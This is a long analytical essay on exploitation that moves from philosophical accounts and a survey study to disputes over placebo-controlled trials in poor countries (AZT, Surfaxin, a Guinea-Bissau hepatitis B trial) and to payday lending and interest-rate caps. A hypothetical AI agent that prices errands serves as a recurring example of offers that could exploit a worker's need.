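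Vrousalis argues that exploitation is wrong because it is disrespectful. His test is whether a person could openly give the other party his reasons without cause for shame or guilt. A firm could comfortably tell a courier that it pays her less because she lives next door and doesn't need the bus, but it could hardly tell her that it pays her less because her rent is due tomorrow. If the wage is the same in both cases, a measure based only on its size can't distinguish them.

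Exploitation doesn't have to be intentional either. Vrousalis describes a poor man who has to sell an expensive coat to buy food. The buyer mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire, offers very little, and exploits him without knowing it. An account like this is easier to apply to an AI agent than Ferguson's, which depends on what the exploiter believed or should have believed.

Richard Arneson objects that profiting from someone's vulnerability isn't wrong unless the terms are unfair. A man who sells sandwiches makes money because other people are hungry, and this seems harmless at an ordinary price. Vrousalis could answer that a customer who can walk to another shop isn't vulnerable in his sense. But if the man is the only seller for miles and still charges the ordinary price, the case seems to fit Vrousalis's definition, at least if the customer comes regularly. It is still hard to see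 what the seller has done wrong.

In *Exploitation as Domination* (2016), Vrousalis replied to Arneson that an account based on fairness misses real cases of exploitation and makes exploitation just another name for unfairness. Ferguson and Roberto Veneziani (2025) question the example of the pit, since coercion, a lack of voluntariness or an unfair price could each explain what is wrong with the offer. They think domination works best when combined with unequal exchange, and only as an account of exploitation under capitalism. They seem right about the pit. Few people would object if the passer-by asked for €5 to replace a torn glove, even though he would have just as much power over the man.

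### What the errand should pay

Suppose similar errands in the city usually pay $24, which covers the bus fare and $10 an hour, and the needs floor is $18. Two women could do the job. One has no other work and would accept $6, while the other has a better alternative and would need $25.

| Measure | Reservation wage of $6 | Reservation wage of $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | $23 | $32.50 |
| Nash solution, if early dollars matter most to the worker | $17.33 | $30 |
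| Going rate | $24 | $24 (she declines) |
| Needs floor | At least $18 | At least $18 (she holds out for $25) |

An even split pays the woman with no other work $9.50 less for the same errand. Her larger gain from the deal, $17 compared with the other woman's $7.50, is an odd justification for paying her less, since it comes from her having started with nothing. Nash's solution has the same problem, and it lowers her pay further when she badly needs the first few dollars.

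The going rate and the needs floor avoid this problem because neither depends on how little a particular worker would accept. A legal cap on interest rates has the same advantage. Steiner's test avoids the problem only if an injustice explains why the worker has no other work. Under Vrousalis's account, it would be wrong to pay her less because she is desperate, but the account doesn't specify what to pay her instead.

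Measuring both women's gains from the same starting point can fix the problem with an even split. If that starting point is the $24 that a worker with an ordinary alternative would need, the even split is $32 for everybody. But someone has to choose the starting point, and most of the moral disagreement is about what it should be.

For the woman with no other work, the measures in the table range from about $17 to $24, so a designer can tell that $7 is too low without knowing which measure is right. The measures don't always agree this closely. In a city full of people who would work for $6, the going rate might also be $7, and for the hiker's water the same measures range from a few dollars to half a million dollars.

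### What people count as exploitation

Philosophers usually test these measures against their own intuitions about invented cases. In a 2026 study in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Ferguson and colleagues checked whether other people share those intuitions.

*How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson, 2022) reports a study whose design was registered in advance. It used 31 short scenarios about making, buying and selling mugs. These varied in whether one side used power over the other, whether the gains were unequal, and whether the two sides dealt with each other directly. Some also mentioned bad luck, unmet basic needs, disrespect or an injustice behind one side's power. Each participant rated how exploitative ten scenarios were, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("maximally"), starting with two controls and continuing with a random selection of the others. Philosophers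 could choose to rate ten more.

The team recruited philosophers through blogs and a mailing to about 2,600 addresses at highly ranked departments. It recruited members of the public on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, first mainly in Britain and then in the United States. The roughly 2,000 participants gave more than 23,000 ratings.

Ferguson and colleagues found that unequal gains and monopoly power reinforce each other in people's judgments of exploitation. When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority of participants chose "not at all exploitative". People judged exploitation especially severe when the power came from an injustice, while disrespect and bad luck mattered much less. Philosophers and the public largely agreed, though philosophers put slightly more weight on power and the public put more on unequal outcomes and disrespect.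 This comparison was exploratory, with no hypothesis set in advance.

These results fit none of the measures exactly. They count against treating exploitation as only an unequal split, since power also mattered, and against treating it as domination regardless of the terms. They partly support Steiner, although power mattered even when no injustice lay behind it. The weak effect of disrespect counts somewhat against Vrousalis, but he means disrespect in how someone uses power, and participants may have pictured ordinary rudeness.

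The study is good evidence about how people use the word "exploitation". A philosopher who defines exploitation purely by unequal gains or purely by power can no longer claim to be describing ordinary usage. The study also makes it less likely that philosophers' intuitions about such cases are just a product of their training. *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026), the team's article in Jacobin, reports that people on the left and right share this understanding, and calls the results a "striking vindication" of the left's structural critique of economic relations. That goes too far, because people can agree that exploitation is the unjust use of power for unequal gain and still disagree about whether an ordinary employer's power is unjust.

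A survey also cannot show that a common intuition is correct. The Psychologist describes experiments by Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) in which people judged a business deal between Brian and George. They thought it was morally appropriate for Brian to put in less effort for the same benefit because he had more potential partners. By that reasoning, the woman with no other work should accept worse terms than the woman who has a choice. The researchers warn that combating inequality may mean going against some of our moral intuitions.

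The mug study also doesn't address the hardest practical problem, which is working out who gains more and who holds the power. Its scenarios gave participants this information, but an agent making a real offer would have to discover it.

| Measure | What it compares | Data it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | The two sides' gains in money | Both reservation prices |
| Nash solution | The two sides' gains in utility | Both reservation prices, and how much each extra dollar matters to each side |
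| Competitive price | The wage and what similar work pays | Pay for similar jobs, and whether undue pressure or ignorance has distorted it |
| Basic needs | The wage and the cost of living | Local living costs, hours worked and expenses |
| Steiner's test | The wage and what it would have been without injustice | Why her options are poor, and who else would have made her an offer |
| Roemer's test | A group's position now and with an equal share of property | Who owns what, and what each group could produce on its own |
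| Vrousalis's account | The firm's actual reason and one it could give her without shame | Whether she can get what she needs elsewhere, and why the firm chose its offer |

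## Clinical trials where the alternative is no treatment

Whether a deal looks unfair depends on the comparison, and medical researchers have argued since the 1990s about which comparison to use. In a controlled trial, some patients get a new treatment and others get an older one, a placebo (an inactive substitute) or nothing. If patients in a poor country would have had no treatment anyway, the sponsor can argue that the control group loses nothing by taking part. Critics answer that an effective treatment exists and the sponsor could have provided it.

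### Short-course AZT

In 1994, researchers in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT could stop many women with HIV from infecting their babies. The women took pills for months during pregnancy and had an infusion during labour, and their babies took the drug for six weeks. About 8% of the babies became infected, compared with 26% on placebo. Rich countries soon adopted the treatment, but it cost about $800 per mother and child, and many clinics in Africa and Asia couldn't give infusions or didn't see women early enough in pregnancy. So researchers designed a much shorter course of pills and tested it against a placebo in countries where the women would otherwise have had no drug.

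Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American campaign group, attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They had found 16 trials in developing countries that tested ways to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their children, and in 15 of them some or all of the women got no antiretroviral drugs. They wanted researchers to compare the short course with the long one instead. Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, likened the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left poor black men with syphilis untreated even after penicillin became available.

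Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the two US agencies funding many of the trials, replied that health ministries needed to know whether the short course was better than nothing. If a trial showed only that the short course was worse than the long one, a ministry that could never afford the long course still wouldn't know whether to buy the short one. They wrote that in Malawi, the long course for one mother and child cost more than 600 times the country's annual health care spending per person. Edward Mbidde, who chaired Uganda's AIDS research committee, rejected the idea that Americans had imposed the trials and said that Ugandans were running them for the good of Ugandans.

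In February 1998, a trial of about 400 women in Bangkok found that the short course halved transmission, from 18.9% to 9.4%, and sponsors stopped giving placebos in similar trials. At those rates, 1,000 infected women outside any trial would have about 190 infected babies. In a trial that gave half of them the short course, they would have about 140. If all of them had the long course, and it worked as well as it did in 1994, they would have about 60. Each side's comparison was therefore correct, since such a trial would prevent about 50 infections compared with no trial and allow about 80 more than the best available treatment would.

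A trial without a placebo was possible, at least in Thailand. Marc Lallemant's team there compared longer and shorter AZT courses in 1,437 women, and dropped the shortest course when 10.5% of babies in that group became infected, compared with 4.1% in the longest-course group. The infection rate in Bangkok's placebo group was 18.9%, so a ministry could tell that even the shortest course was much better than no treatment. But that comparison depends on data from a placebo trial. Researchers in West Africa had less comparable data on untreated women, because most mothers there breastfed and could also pass on the virus that way. The AZT placebo trials had a real scientific case, so they are the hardest of the three disputes to judge.

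### Surfaxin

The case for a placebo was much weaker in a trial of Surfaxin that Discovery Laboratories, an American company, planned in 2001. Surfaxin was an artificial version of surfactant, the substance that keeps the lungs' air sacs from collapsing. Many premature babies have too little surfactant and develop respiratory distress syndrome, which can kill them. Several other surfactant drugs were already sold in the United States and cut deaths among these babies by about a third.

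The company proposed to enrol 650 premature babies at hospitals in Bolivia and other Latin American countries that couldn't afford surfactant. Half would get Surfaxin and half a placebo. The company would also supply ventilators and improve newborn care for everyone in the trial. It planned to sell Surfaxin mainly in the United States and Europe, where no ethics committee would have allowed the placebo group.

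Public Citizen objected again. Robert Temple, a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pointed out that all the premature babies would have been better off, because all of them would get better care and half would also get surfactant. This is the non-worseness claim, and it was correct as a comparison with no trial.

The company then dropped the placebo and tested Surfaxin against surfactants already in use, in about 1,300 babies, many of them in Latin America. It published the results in 2005. Surfaxin did better than the older artificial product that was its main comparison, and the FDA approved it in 2012. So the company could get its evidence without leaving any baby untreated. A placebo trial would have been smaller and probably quicker, which would have helped the company but harmed babies.

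### The hepatitis B birth dose in Guinea-Bissau

In December 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) awarded the University of Southern Denmark about $1.6 million over five years for a vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau. Abene (2025) reported that the university did not have to compete for the grant. The trial was to take place at the Bandim Health Project, a Danish-Guinean research centre that has worked in the country since 1978.

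The researchers planned to enrol 14,000 newborns and give half of them a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. The other half would get it only from six weeks of age, as every child in Guinea-Bissau already did. The team accepted that the vaccine prevents hepatitis B and wanted to know whether a dose at birth has other effects on children's health, good or bad. Earlier studies in Guinea-Bissau and The Gambia had raised questions about a possible link to higher mortality, according to Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026), a reprint of a BBC report. The government intended to introduce the birth dose for everyone by 2028, and the Bandim Health Project called the time until then a "unique window of opportunity".

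Hepatitis B often passes from mother to child during birth. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau* of February 2026 says that a birth dose prevents 70% to 95% of these infections. About 90% of newborns who become infected carry the virus for life, with a high risk of cirrhosis and liver cancer. WHO also rejected the appeal to local conditions, saying that "exploiting scarcity is not ethical." It said that the researchers should at least have screened pregnant women and vaccinated the babies of those who were infected. BMJ Group's *Controversial African vaccine trial likened to Tuskegee is “cancelled”* reports that Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, similarly said that the trial exploited a vaccine shortage to find a study population.

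A University of Washington global health group also objected on scientific grounds, because the vaccine's main benefit, preventing cirrhosis and cancer, usually appears decades later. A trial that measured only early illness and death could find harms from the birth dose but would miss most of its benefit.

The Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026) defended the design on the grounds that no child would get fewer vaccines than under national policy and half would get an extra one, so fewer babies would be exposed to infection than without the trial. The researchers had considered screening the mothers but worried about identifying infected women who had no guaranteed access to treatment. This is a poor reason for leaving the babies unprotected, because not testing a mother doesn't remove her infection, and the team already had the vaccine her baby needed.

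Guinea-Bissau's health minister halted the trial in January 2026, and the Danish university put it on hold soon afterwards. The researchers then redesigned it to screen mothers, vaccinate the babies of infected mothers immediately, and give the control group a saline placebo, according to the Bandim Health Project's *Non-Specific effects of Vaccines and Vitamins (NSE)*. Ethics committees in both countries backed the new design. But the minister said in October that the suspension still stood, and police seized a batch of the vaccines. In early November the BBC and others reported that the country had cancelled the trial. The university says the trial had not enrolled anyone, according to News Made Clear's *Guinea-Bissau rejects US-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial* (2026).

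The Bandim Health Project's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) estimates that about 15% of mothers may be infected. (WHO's figure for all adults is over 12%, while news reports say nearly one in five.) At 15%, about 2,100 of 14,000 newborns would have an infected mother.

| What happens | Babies of infected mothers who get a birth dose |
|---|---|
| No trial, and no national programme yet | 0 |
| Original trial | About 1,050 |
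| Redesigned trial, if it were the same size | About 2,100 |
| National programme that reaches everyone | About 2,100 |

Even the original trial was better for these babies than no trial, so cancelling it leaves them worse off unless the national programme starts early. That may happen, as WHO's representative in the country told the BBC that officials were considering a start in the first quarter of 2027. The redesign also counts against the original plan, because the researchers were willing to run a version that protected the babies at greatest risk. Critics of the Surfaxin trial who compared it only with no trial would also have missed the most important option, a better trial.

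### What researchers owe the control group

In research ethics, this dispute is about the "standard of care", the treatment that a control group should get. Defenders of the three trials judged them by the local standard, which was no treatment, while critics judged them by the best treatment available anywhere.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known code for medical research, mostly supports the critics. The current version, from October 2024, requires researchers to test a new intervention against the "best proven intervention(s)". They may use a placebo or no treatment if nothing has been proven to work. If something has, they need compelling scientific reasons for withholding it, and participants must face no "additional risks of serious or irreversible harm" as a result. Risks are "additional" if they exceed those under the best proven treatment, not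 those the patient would have faced at home. HIV infection, death from respiratory distress and lifelong hepatitis B are all serious or irreversible, so none of the three original designs would seem to pass.

The Bandim Health Project's *Ethical Questions Raised About the planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Trial* points out that people have disputed how to apply "best proven" in poor countries since the AZT trials. It argues that researchers must be able to study questions that matter locally, and that ethical judgments must consider what a local health system can sustain. That is a good argument for testing cheap treatments, but a less convincing reason to withhold one that the country has already decided to adopt.

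The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) publishes more detailed guidelines, which it last revised with WHO in 2016. They allow researchers to withhold an established treatment for compelling scientific reasons only if doing so results in no more than a minor increase above minimal risk.

But if a sponsor could have stayed in Pennsylvania and left patients in Bolivia untreated, why would it owe them treatment once it runs a trial there? *'Relief of oppression'* (Lavery, Bandewar and colleagues, 2010) summarizes a plausible answer from the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins. She thinks placebo trials shock people because the researchers ignore a duty to rescue someone when rescue is easy. A doctor standing beside a baby with a working drug in the cupboard is in a different position from a company on another continent. On this view, the sponsor takes on the duty by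 arriving, and refusing an easy rescue shows disrespect for the person who needed it. The sponsor can object that treating everyone would destroy the comparison the trial was meant to make. This objection has some force in the AZT case but very little in the Surfaxin case.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Earlier versions of both codes were easier to read as lists of people to keep out of research. The 2024 Declaration describes some people and communities as "in a situation of more vulnerability" because of factors that may be "fixed or contextual and dynamic". For example, a woman can be vulnerable because the nearest clinic has no drugs, and stop being vulnerable when it gets some. The Declaration also warns that excluding such people can deepen their disadvantage, and says that "the harms of exclusion must be considered and weighed against the harms of inclusion".

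Research with people in situations of particular vulnerability must be "responsive to their health needs and priorities", and they must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include them only if the study can't be done with a less vulnerable group, or if excluding them would make their disadvantage worse. CIOMS likewise avoids treating whole classes of people as vulnerable. Under its guideline 15, researchers and ethics committees must ensure "specific protections" for vulnerable individuals and groups. The commentary says to identify what makes each of them vulnerable, since a person who can't read needs different help from one who can't leave a hospital.

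The condition about less vulnerable groups has a loophole. Discovery Laboratories couldn't have run its placebo trial on American babies, but only because Americans would have considered it unethical. If that counted as a reason to go to Bolivia, the rule would send the least ethical trials to the poorest countries. The separate limit on placebos closes the loophole in this case, and reviewers could close it generally by accepting only scientific reasons why a study can't take place elsewhere.

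### What sponsors owe the host community

The rules on control groups protect the people in the trial. Other rules concern their neighbours, who are not in it but may share the poverty that brought the researchers there.

The older of these rules is "reasonable availability". If a trial shows that a product works, the sponsor must make it reasonably available to the host population afterwards. CIOMS wrote a version of it into its 1993 guidelines. Under the current guidelines, sponsors should make every effort to provide the product as soon as possible. The Declaration of Helsinki has a narrower rule, under which the sponsor and researchers must arrange before a trial starts for participants who still need a beneficial treatment at the end to get it.

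In 2001, a group of researchers and ethicists, many of them from Africa, met in Malawi and criticized reasonable availability. They argued that exploitation depends on how much a community gets in return for what it gives, while reasonable availability specifies only what kind of benefit it gets. Early trials rarely produce a usable product, and many later ones fail, so a community can bear all the burdens and be owed nothing. In the Surfaxin case, the ventilators would have been useful at once, but a promise made in 2001 to supply the drug after approval would have brought the community nothing for eleven years. The company then stopped selling the drug in 2015.

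The group proposed a "fair benefits" framework instead, which works roughly like this:

1. The sponsor and the community list what the community could gain, from medical care and jobs during the trial to clinics, training, a share of the profits or the product itself afterwards.
2. They negotiate over the list, and the community decides whether the package is fair in view of the burdens and of what the sponsor stands to gain. It must be free to refuse.
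3. They publish the agreement, so that other communities can see what earlier ones obtained.

This approach is more flexible, and it treats people in poor countries as capable of judging their own interests. But it can't settle a dispute like the one over Surfaxin, because a new hospital wing for the district doesn't help a baby who dies in the placebo group. Trials therefore need rules about the control group as well as rules about the community's share.

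### Bargaining from a weak position

The negotiation is also the framework's weakest point. In *Research at the Auction Block* (2010), the philosophers Alex John London and Kevin Zollman argue that bargaining of this kind lets sponsors profit from deprivation. Suppose a sponsor would pay up to $1 million to run a trial in any one of three districts. The districts already have different amounts of health care, so the least they would accept is a package worth $100,000 in the poorest, $150,000 in the second and $400,000 in the third. If the sponsor talks only to the poorest district and they split the surplus evenly, that district gets $550,000. If the sponsor invites all three to compete, the poorest can win by offering to accept just under $150,000. Publishing past agreements might help districts hold out for more, but sponsors would also learn who has settled for the least.

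Defenders of fair benefits don't deny that the background is unjust. Lavery and colleagues report that Ezekiel Emanuel, a leading advocate of the framework, says the benefits are meant to prevent exploitation, not to repair global injustice. London objects that this approach will "screen out" how a community came to be poor, and he thinks researchers from rich democracies share a duty to remedy some of that injustice. A minimum level of benefits, set without considering how little a district would accept, seems to solve the auction problem without requiring each research team to remedy past injustice. Governments in a region could set this minimum together.

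A case in Nairobi shows how hard it would be to meet the wider duty. For more than 25 years, Kenyan and Canadian scientists followed a group of sex workers in the Majengo slum, some of whom resisted HIV infection. The women got free treatment, condoms and later antiretroviral drugs. They also elected leaders who negotiated with the researchers. In 2006, the journalist Stephanie Nolen reported that the researchers had won tens of millions of dollars in funding, while women who had been in the study for decades still earned about $0.80 per client. She suggested that the scientists should have helped the women leave sex work.

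Lavery and colleagues, some of whom ran the study, reply that a failed attempt to leave sex work could be deadly. Women who took breaks from it lost their resistance to HIV and were at greater risk if they returned. They propose that an increasing share of the benefits should go toward reducing whatever limits participants' freedom. For example, researchers who pay for a clinic should also make sure it doesn't turn sex workers away. This demand is modest, but a research team can meet it. The organizing that came with the study also gave the women some new bargaining power, including with clients who refused condoms.

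*Benefits and payments for research participants* (Molyneux, Mulupi and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 38 studies at a large research centre in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, and interviewed staff from eight of them. The most common benefits for participants were medical care and a lunch or snack. Most of the cash only repaid bus fares, but staff said that participants often described it as a benefit. People who see reimbursement as a benefit are probably easy to underpay.

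Staff reported that benefits caused quarrels in families and villages over who qualified, and made some people suspicious of the researchers' motives. Staff disagreed about the remedy. Some saw research as a partnership based on goodwill and wanted to keep it from becoming commercial, while others thought a wealthy institution should give poor participants as much as it could. A middle group preferred to work through the Ministry of Health to strengthen local health services for everyone.

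*Benefits in Cash or in Kind?* (Njue, Molyneux and colleagues, 2015) reports the views of residents of the area rather than employees, drawn from workshops and small discussion groups with 90 people. The residents thought that paying too little for people's time could seriously harm the poorest, and that cash was often the best way to cover participants' costs. They also saw dangers in large cash payments, including family conflict and undue inducement. They valued benefits for the whole community, but not as a substitute for what participants themselves should get. This is a problem for the middle group among the staff, because a better-stocked clinic helps everyone nearby but doesn't replace the day's earnings a mother lost by bringing her child for a blood test.

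### Independent review

These rules would do little if sponsors judged their own compliance, so a research ethics committee reads the plan before anyone enrols and can demand changes or refuse approval. Under the 2024 Declaration, the committee must be independent enough to resist undue influence from researchers and sponsors. The Declaration also requires committees in both the sponsoring and the host country to approve an international study. Independent review matters most for people with few alternatives, because a patient with other options can avoid a bad trial by going elsewhere.

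In Guinea-Bissau, ethics review worked badly at first. The national ethics committee approved the original trial on November 5, 2025, three weeks before a military coup. The new government's health minister said the six-member committee had never met about it, according to Face2Face Africa. But a committee official told *The New York Times* that the committee had reviewed and approved the study, Medical Brief reported. Schreiber's *‘It’s the sovereignty of the country’* (2026) reports that the researchers had apparently sought no ethics approval in Denmark or the United States. The dean of the Danish university's health faculty said there might have been conflicts of interest in the local approval, according to CIDRAP's *Danish university places hold on controversial hepatitis B vaccine study in Guinea-Bissau*.

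The later review was more thorough but not entirely independent either. The Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) records that the Danish committee belonged to the university and could only give advice. The dean formally decided to go ahead. His approval was not automatic, since he had put the trial on hold in February, but he was still deciding about a grant to his own university.

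By October, both committees had supported the redesigned trial but the health minister still opposed it, so formal approval didn't settle who could speak for the country. "Let the community decide" is hard to apply when a community's institutions disagree, and the parents whose babies might have taken part had no obvious way to be heard.

### What other fields can borrow

A lender or a hiring platform could adopt two features of this system. Medical sponsors have duties to people who never signed a consent form. A firm whose agents hire couriers at $7 may likewise owe something to other couriers whose pay falls as a result, even if every courier it hires has validly agreed. Under the fair benefits approach, one way to work out what the firm owes is to negotiate with representatives of the whole group, above a minimum that doesn't depend on how desperate the couriers are.

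The other feature is a reviewer who gains nothing if the deal goes ahead. The firm wants to pay as little as possible to have a package fetched, so it is a poor judge of whether its offers are fair, and the woman's need for the money makes it hard for her to object. Whether such a check could be built into an AI agent is a separate problem.

The same procedure wouldn't work for an AI agent's offers, though. Committees in two countries took eleven months, from the first approval to the last, to approve one trial of 14,000 babies. An agent that made one offer a minute would reach 14,000 people in under ten days. Reviewers couldn't read each offer beforehand, so they would have to examine the agent's pricing rule and then check a sample of its deals.

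Trials also have a public purpose, so a committee can accept some risk to participants for the sake of future patients. It can also reject a trial that wouldn't advance knowledge, even if the participants would gain from it. An errand has no such purpose, so the firm can't ask the woman to accept worse terms for the sake of future couriers, and failing to advance knowledge isn't a reason to reject the errand.

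Requiring the best proven treatment for a control group makes sense partly because doctors have a duty to care for their patients. A firm that hires someone to run an errand doesn't have a doctor's duty to that person. The equivalent requirement for the firm would be to match the best wage that anyone pays anywhere for the errand, and hardly any firm would hire on those terms.

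## Lending to people no one else will lend to

A payday loan is a small loan that the borrower has to repay on her next payday. Suppose a woman borrows $300 for two weeks at a fee of $45. The fee is 15% of the loan, and a year has about 26 two-week periods, so the annual rate is about 391%. If she can't repay on time, some lenders let her pay the $45 and keep the $300 for another two weeks. After ten weeks of this, she has paid $225 in fees and still owes the $300.

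These are ordinary terms. Caskey (2010), in *Payday Lending*, puts the usual American charge at 15% to 20% of the loan. An annual rate makes a single loan sound worse than it is, because $45 may be much less than the woman would lose by going two weeks without a car. A loan that stretches to ten weeks is harder to defend, and how often that happens is one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

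### Exploitation or an expensive service

The political scientist Robert Mayer used payday loans to work out what exploitation is. In *Payday loans and exploitation* (2003), he draws two standards from the policy debate, one based on sufficiency and the other on relative advantage. The sufficiency standard forbids more deals than the relative-advantage standard, which shows when to make an exception to the ban for the weaker party's sake. So on Mayer's view, a lender can be exploiting a borrower even if she should be allowed to take the loan.

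The accusation of exploitation fits the borrower's position well, since she needs cash urgently and has nowhere else to get it. Lenders' pricing also supports it. According to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*, a summary by a research network that runs experiments on poverty, the major payday lenders in Indiana all charge the most that state law allows, which is $44 on a $300 loan. If they were competing on price, some should be charging less.

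Defenders answer that small loans to risky borrowers cost a lot to make. Seven Pillars Institute's *Payday Lending* cites studies that put lenders' profit margins below 10%. At that margin, less than $4.50 of the $45 fee on a two-week $300 loan is profit, and a lender that made no profit would still have to charge about 350% a year. *Credit for me but not for thee* (Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller, 2023) cites an estimate that a lender charging 36% a year needs to lend about $2,900 to break even on a loan. At that rate, a $300 loan earns $4.14 in two weeks. If one borrower in fifty never repaid, defaults would cost the lender an average of $6 per loan, more than the interest it earned, before it paid for staff or rent.

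This is a good argument against treating the 391% as proof of exploitation, but it doesn't show that the fee is as low as it could be. The United States has more payday lending outlets than Starbucks cafés, according to Seven Pillars Institute. If lenders compete by opening shops instead of cutting fees, each shop serves few customers and the fees pay for idle staff. Borrowers would then overpay even though nobody was getting rich, and no single lender could fix this by giving up its profit.

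### Whether borrowers know what they are taking on

The economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues surveyed 1,205 borrowers at 41 stores of one Indiana lender in early 2019. They asked borrowers how likely they were to take out another payday loan within eight weeks, then checked a database of all payday loans in the state. J-PAL reports that borrowers put the chance at 70% on average, and that 74% of them borrowed again.

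People who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months did much worse than average, underestimating their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. They are the most likely to think they are paying $45 when they will end up paying several times that.

The researchers also promised some borrowers $100 if they stayed out of payday debt for eight weeks. These borrowers expected the offer to cut their chance of borrowing again to 50%, but 70% borrowed again. The bonus barely changed what people did, though it was worth more than two fees. Perhaps they didn't have the money to stop. They also seem to have had trouble with self-control and to have known it, since 54% said they would very much like extra motivation to avoid these loans and only 10% wanted none.

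The database covers every payday lender in the state, so borrowers who switch lenders are not mistaken for people who have stopped borrowing. This makes the study strong evidence about how well people predict their own borrowing. It is much weaker evidence that the loans are good for them, because someone with no alternative can correctly predict that she will borrow again in two weeks.

The researchers had to use a model to compare policies. In it, banning payday loans or tightening the limit on their size could leave borrowers worse off, while making people wait 30 days after three loans in a row seemed to help them. The waiting rule still lets people borrow in an emergency but keeps them from extending the debt to ten weeks.

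### What happened when governments capped the price

Illinois capped consumer loans at 36% a year in March 2021, with an exemption for banks and credit unions. Payday loans disappeared there rather than getting cheaper. According to supporters of the law cited in River County News' *State Interest Rate Cap has saved Illinois consumers more than $600 Million*, high-cost loans fell from 1.04 million in 2019, with $607.4 million in fees, to 105 in 2022, with $1,279 in fees. Woodstock Institute's *The PLPA Is Still Working; But the Predatory Lenders Strike Back!* reports that the state had 518 licensed payday stores in 2011 and now has none, and describes consumer lending as "robust".

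Calling the $600 million a saving assumes the loans helped nobody. A borrower who no longer pays $45 for a loan to keep her car running saves that money but may lose her job. The number of loans had already fallen to about 637,000 in 2020, before the law existed, so the pandemic accounts for some of the drop.

Bolen and colleagues compared unsecured instalment loans, which people repay in equal payments over a longer period, in Illinois and Missouri, which has no cap, in the six months before and after the law. Subprime borrowers, who have poor credit scores, received 38% fewer loans than they would have if Illinois had followed Missouri's trend. The average subprime loan grew by 35%, as expected if small loans no longer covered their costs. Loans to prime borrowers rose by 16%, although that gain wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero in a comparison of counties. Banks and credit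 unions were free to replace the lost loans but replaced few of them.

The comparison assumes that the two states were following the same trend beforehand, and the researchers had only two quarters of earlier data to check this. A lenders' trade association provided the data on terms that left the researchers in control of the work.

The evidence on borrowers' lives comes from a survey by another trade association, which emailed about 38,860 customers of four lenders that had left Illinois. It got 699 replies, a response rate below 2%. Of those who replied, 39% said their finances had worsened since the lender left and 11% said they had improved. About half had paid bills late and run up fees because they couldn't borrow. People who missed their lender were probably more likely to answer, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell from these figures how common such harm was.

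*The Unintended Effects of Interest Rate Caps* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for Liberty Street Economics, covers Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota, which all adopted 36% caps between 2016 and 2022. Five quarters after the caps, the tenth of borrowers with the worst credit scores owed about $2,000 less than similar people in states without caps. The two groups hadn't differed significantly beforehand. Yet the riskiest borrowers in the states with caps were no less likely to fall 90 days behind on their debts.

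A $2,000 drop is too large to consist of payday loans, most of which don't appear in ordinary credit records, so the study is about larger loans. It also can't measure the interest people no longer paid or the meals they skipped. In a companion post, Liberty Street Economics reports that lending to somewhat safer borrowers rose after the caps, so total lending fell only slightly. Much of the credit went to people who already had better alternatives.

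Starting in 2013, Chile lowered its cap on interest rates by about 20 percentage points. Using records of individual loans, Cuesta and Sepúlveda found in *Price Regulation in Credit Markets* that the average interest rate fell by 9% and the number of loans by 19%. The average can fall because the most expensive loans are no longer made, so people who could still borrow didn't necessarily save 9%. Their model of how people apply for and repay loans implies that borrowers lost on balance, and that the riskiest lost most.

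Madeira (2019) studied the same reform by comparing households whose risk would have put their interest rates just above the new cap with households just below it. Those just above the cap were 8.7% less likely to get credit. The two groups were otherwise similar, so the cap is the likely cause, but the comparison is weak evidence about people far above it.

The evidence is fairly consistent that tight caps cut off the riskiest borrowers, but much less clear on whether losing the loans hurts them. The New York Fed economists found neither the drop in missed payments that supporters of caps would expect nor the rise that opponents would expect, though their estimates were imprecise.

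Opponents also warn that people will turn to criminals. Mayer (2012) notes in *Loan Sharks, Interest-Rate Caps, and Deregulation* how often advocates of deregulation raise "the specter of the loan shark". In the Illinois survey, roughly one in ten respondents had borrowed from a disreputable source when they couldn't borrow from a lender, while about three in ten had turned to family and friends.

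### Charging for risk and charging for need

Payday lenders do little to assess their customers, and in Indiana everyone who borrows the same amount pays the same fee. An algorithm could change that by predicting either how likely a borrower is to repay or how badly she needs the money.

Let L be the loan, c the lender's cost of making it, p the chance that the borrower repays nothing, and f the fee. The lender breaks even when

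(1 − p) × (L + f) = L + c

Suppose each $300 loan costs the lender $20 to make. If 5% of borrowers don't repay, the break-even fee is about $37. If 10% don't repay, it is about $56. Imagine three borrowers. Ana could borrow from her sister instead and would pay a fee of at most $40. Bea and Carla would each lose a week's wages without a car repair and would each pay a fee of up to $150.

| Borrower | Chance of default | Most she would pay | Fee based on risk | Fee based on need |
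|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | $40 | $37 | $40 |
| Bea | 5% | $150 | $37 | $150 |
| Carla | 10% | $150 | $56 | $150 |

With fees based on risk, Carla pays $19 more than Bea because lenders lose more money on people like Carla. The difference covers unpaid loans, so the lender doesn't keep it. With fees based on need, Bea pays $110 more than Ana, although the two cost the lender exactly the same. The lender keeps that money, which it gets by working out that Bea has nowhere else to go, just as the errand agent worked out the woman's reservation wage. A lender could openly tell Carla why she pays more than Bea, but it would have trouble telling Bea why she pays more than Ana.

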